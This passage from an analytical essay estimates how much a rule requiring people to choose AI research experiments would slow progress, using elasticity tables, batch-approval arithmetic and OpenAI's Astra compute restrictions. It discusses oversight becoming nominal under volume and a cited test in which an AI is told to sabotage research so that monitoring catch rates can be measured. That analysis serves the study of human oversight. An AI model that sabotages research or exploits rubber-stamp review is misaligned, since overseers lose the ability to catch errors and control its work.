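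The creators scripted the guidance in advance, so the experiment shows what good advice can do if somebody gives it at the right moment. Guidance at every stage did worse than guidance at six, even though it included the same six. The creators think that routine approvals at unimportant stages added noise, but with only ten topics the difference could easily be luck. Six waits of 12 hours would add three days to a project, which is tolerable for a month-long investigation but far too long for one that takes an afternoon.

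*AutoResearchClaw* also has a mode that pauses for human input only when the system's confidence is low. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has tended to overrule the system, and less often where she has tended to agree. With this mode, a rule requiring human choice would slow research much less, but the system would select which decisions people make, and it would never pause over a mistake made with high confidence.

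Once AI chooses better than people do, the rule starts to lower the quality of experiments. Doubling the accuracy of choices in the selection model raised their yield by 1.5 to 2 times, so those are reasonable figures to try. The next table uses the earlier example in which direction takes 5% of the original work, AI does its own tasks 20 times faster and compute is fixed. It shows how many times faster research would go if AI took over all the direction from people who had been picking every experiment:

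| Elasticity | AI chooses equally well | AI's choices yield 1.5 times as much | AI's choices yield twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The last column is the same for every elasticity because doubling both inputs doubles the output, however well one can replace the other. In this example, letting AI direct the research roughly doubles the supply of thinking, and choices that yield twice as much have the same effect as twice as many chips. If AI had much better taste than people, the rule would therefore slow research a lot, even in a laboratory where compute is the main limit on progress.

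Much of this loss disappears if people may accept the AI system's proposals. Suppose the system's experiments yield twice as much as a person's, and she replaces one in ten of its proposals with her own. The average yield falls from 2 to 1.9 times that of her own experiments, so research without her would go only about 5% faster. If she replaces half of the proposals, it would go 33% faster. If she accepts them all, no quality is lost, but the AI system has made every choice.

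A researcher who approves an AI's proposed experiments in batches might improve on its choices by rejecting only its mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a large study in which an AI system narrowed the options and a person chose among those left. Together they did better than either alone. This may not carry over to choosing AI experiments, but it suggests that batch approval could be useful even after AI chooses better than people on average.

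### Approval without choice

People can't give this sort of attention to thousands of proposals. Someone with an hour to approve the queue of 2,400 runs has 1.5 seconds for each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, which tends to happen when output is easy to increase but review capacity grows slowly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about AI research, predicting that volume will overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. It also argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless.

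The easiest way to comply with a batch approval rule is to approve everything, and a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to do that. An inspector would have trouble detecting this from the records, because a person who approves 99% of proposals may not be reading them, or the proposals may be very good.

A better check would be to slip some deliberately bad experiments into the batch and count how many the person rejects. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an AI system is told to sabotage research and the company measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. With such a test, the company would also have to allow enough time for real decisions, so the rule would slow research more than it appears to on paper.

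### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models, imposed on 7 August 2026, suggest how a laboratory responds when a rule limits one kind of work. Astra had to run in more secure research environments, and its chip allocation fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in question, and that total use fell by only about 2%. How much research the company lost depends on how valuable the experiments that other models ran instead were. If they were as valuable per chip as the Astra-class models' experiments, the company lost about 2% of the research the chips would have produced. If they were half as valuable, the loss was about 9%, and if they were worthless, it was 15%.

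This suggests that limiting one kind of work without reducing the chips available will mostly redirect research. For example, if a rule required human choice only for experiments on the largest models, a laboratory could let AI direct more experiments on smaller ones, and some of what it learned would apply to the largest models too. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use the compute that new controls free up.

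A security restriction is an imperfect comparison for an autonomy rule because it changed where one class of models could run but left the same people choosing experiments. Most of the Astra work in the weeks before 7 August was also meant to test safety and security improvements, so the restriction displaced relatively little ordinary research. The figures cover only one week, and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Most laboratories could probably fill a week with useful experiments from their backlog, but a permanent rule would eventually exhaust it.

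The most important difference is whether a person must choose the replacement experiments. In August, researchers could fill the freed chips with experiments on other models, and they could use as much help from AI as before. Under a rule that covers all experiments, a person would have to choose each replacement. If people were already choosing as fast as they could, the freed chips would stay idle or run experiments that nobody had thought about much. The 85% is therefore probably too optimistic for a laboratory that is short of human decisions, though it may be about right for one with a long list of good experiments waiting.

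### When the rule costs little and when it costs much

The table covers these conditions, and each figure is the pace without the rule divided by the pace with it. The rows overlap, so their figures shouldn't be multiplied together.

| Condition | Rule costs little | Rule costs much |
|---|---|---|
| Run length, with a 12-hour wait for each choice | 72-hour runs: 1.17, or about 1 with a full queue | Half-hour runs that depend on one another: 25 |
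| Elasticity, if AI and people choose equally well | 0.5: 1.05 | 1: 1.4 |
| Relative taste, if people pick every experiment | People choose better: 1 or slightly less | AI's choices yield twice as much: 2 |
| Form of the rule, at an elasticity of 1 and equal taste | Goal-setting: 1.05 | Run-by-run choice: 1.4 |

The figure for goal-setting assumes that people still do a tenth of the work of directing research, or half a day of the original 100-day project. At an elasticity of 0.5, this would reduce research speed by only half a percent. If batch approval takes half the time of run-by-run choice, it reduces speed by between 2% and 21% over the same range of elasticities. These figures measure the effect of the human time spent on direction and assume that the chips stay busy meanwhile.

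The 25-fold slowdown of small experiments is an upper limit. A sensible laboratory would avoid it by approving small experiments in batches, or by running fewer of them and more large ones. If the rule banned batch approval, most of the small, fast searches that agents do best, such as Karpathy's 700 changes in two days, would become impractical. A rule could avoid this by requiring human choice only above a certain amount of compute. People would then decide on the runs that last for days, where waiting for a decision adds little to the total time, and agents could test small ideas freely.

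That design becomes less effective if AI gets better at learning from small experiments, because more of the progress would then happen below the threshold, where nobody has to approve anything. Regulators would have to lower the threshold over time, and the rule would slow research more as they did.

Laboratories might slow down even without a rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are in their monitoring of AI systems, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). If a company already holds back experiments until people have checked them for safety, the same people could also approve the research direction with little added delay.

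If the ratio is 1.1, a laboratory that follows the rule for a year would end up about 33 days behind where it would otherwise have been. That would be good news for people who want the rule for its own sake, because a company could adopt it without falling far behind its rivals, and governments could require it without giving up much of what AI research produces. If the ratio is 2, the laboratory would fall half a year behind and have a strong reason to resist or evade the rule.

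If human choice delays a laboratory by only 33 days a year, AI research with people choosing the experiments runs at 91% of the speed it would without them. That should disappoint people who want the rule in order to slow AI improving AI. A government that wanted a substantial delay would have to limit something else, such as compute. Advocates can't consistently tell companies that the rule will hardly delay them and tell the public that it will slow AI research much over the same period. They could consistently claim that the delay is small now and will grow once AI chooses better experiments than people do, but that is also when companies would have the strongest reason to approve whatever their AI proposes.

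Besides slowing research, such a rule could serve to help people notice errors and sabotage. Pachocki also wants automated research to keep people involved in improving AI.
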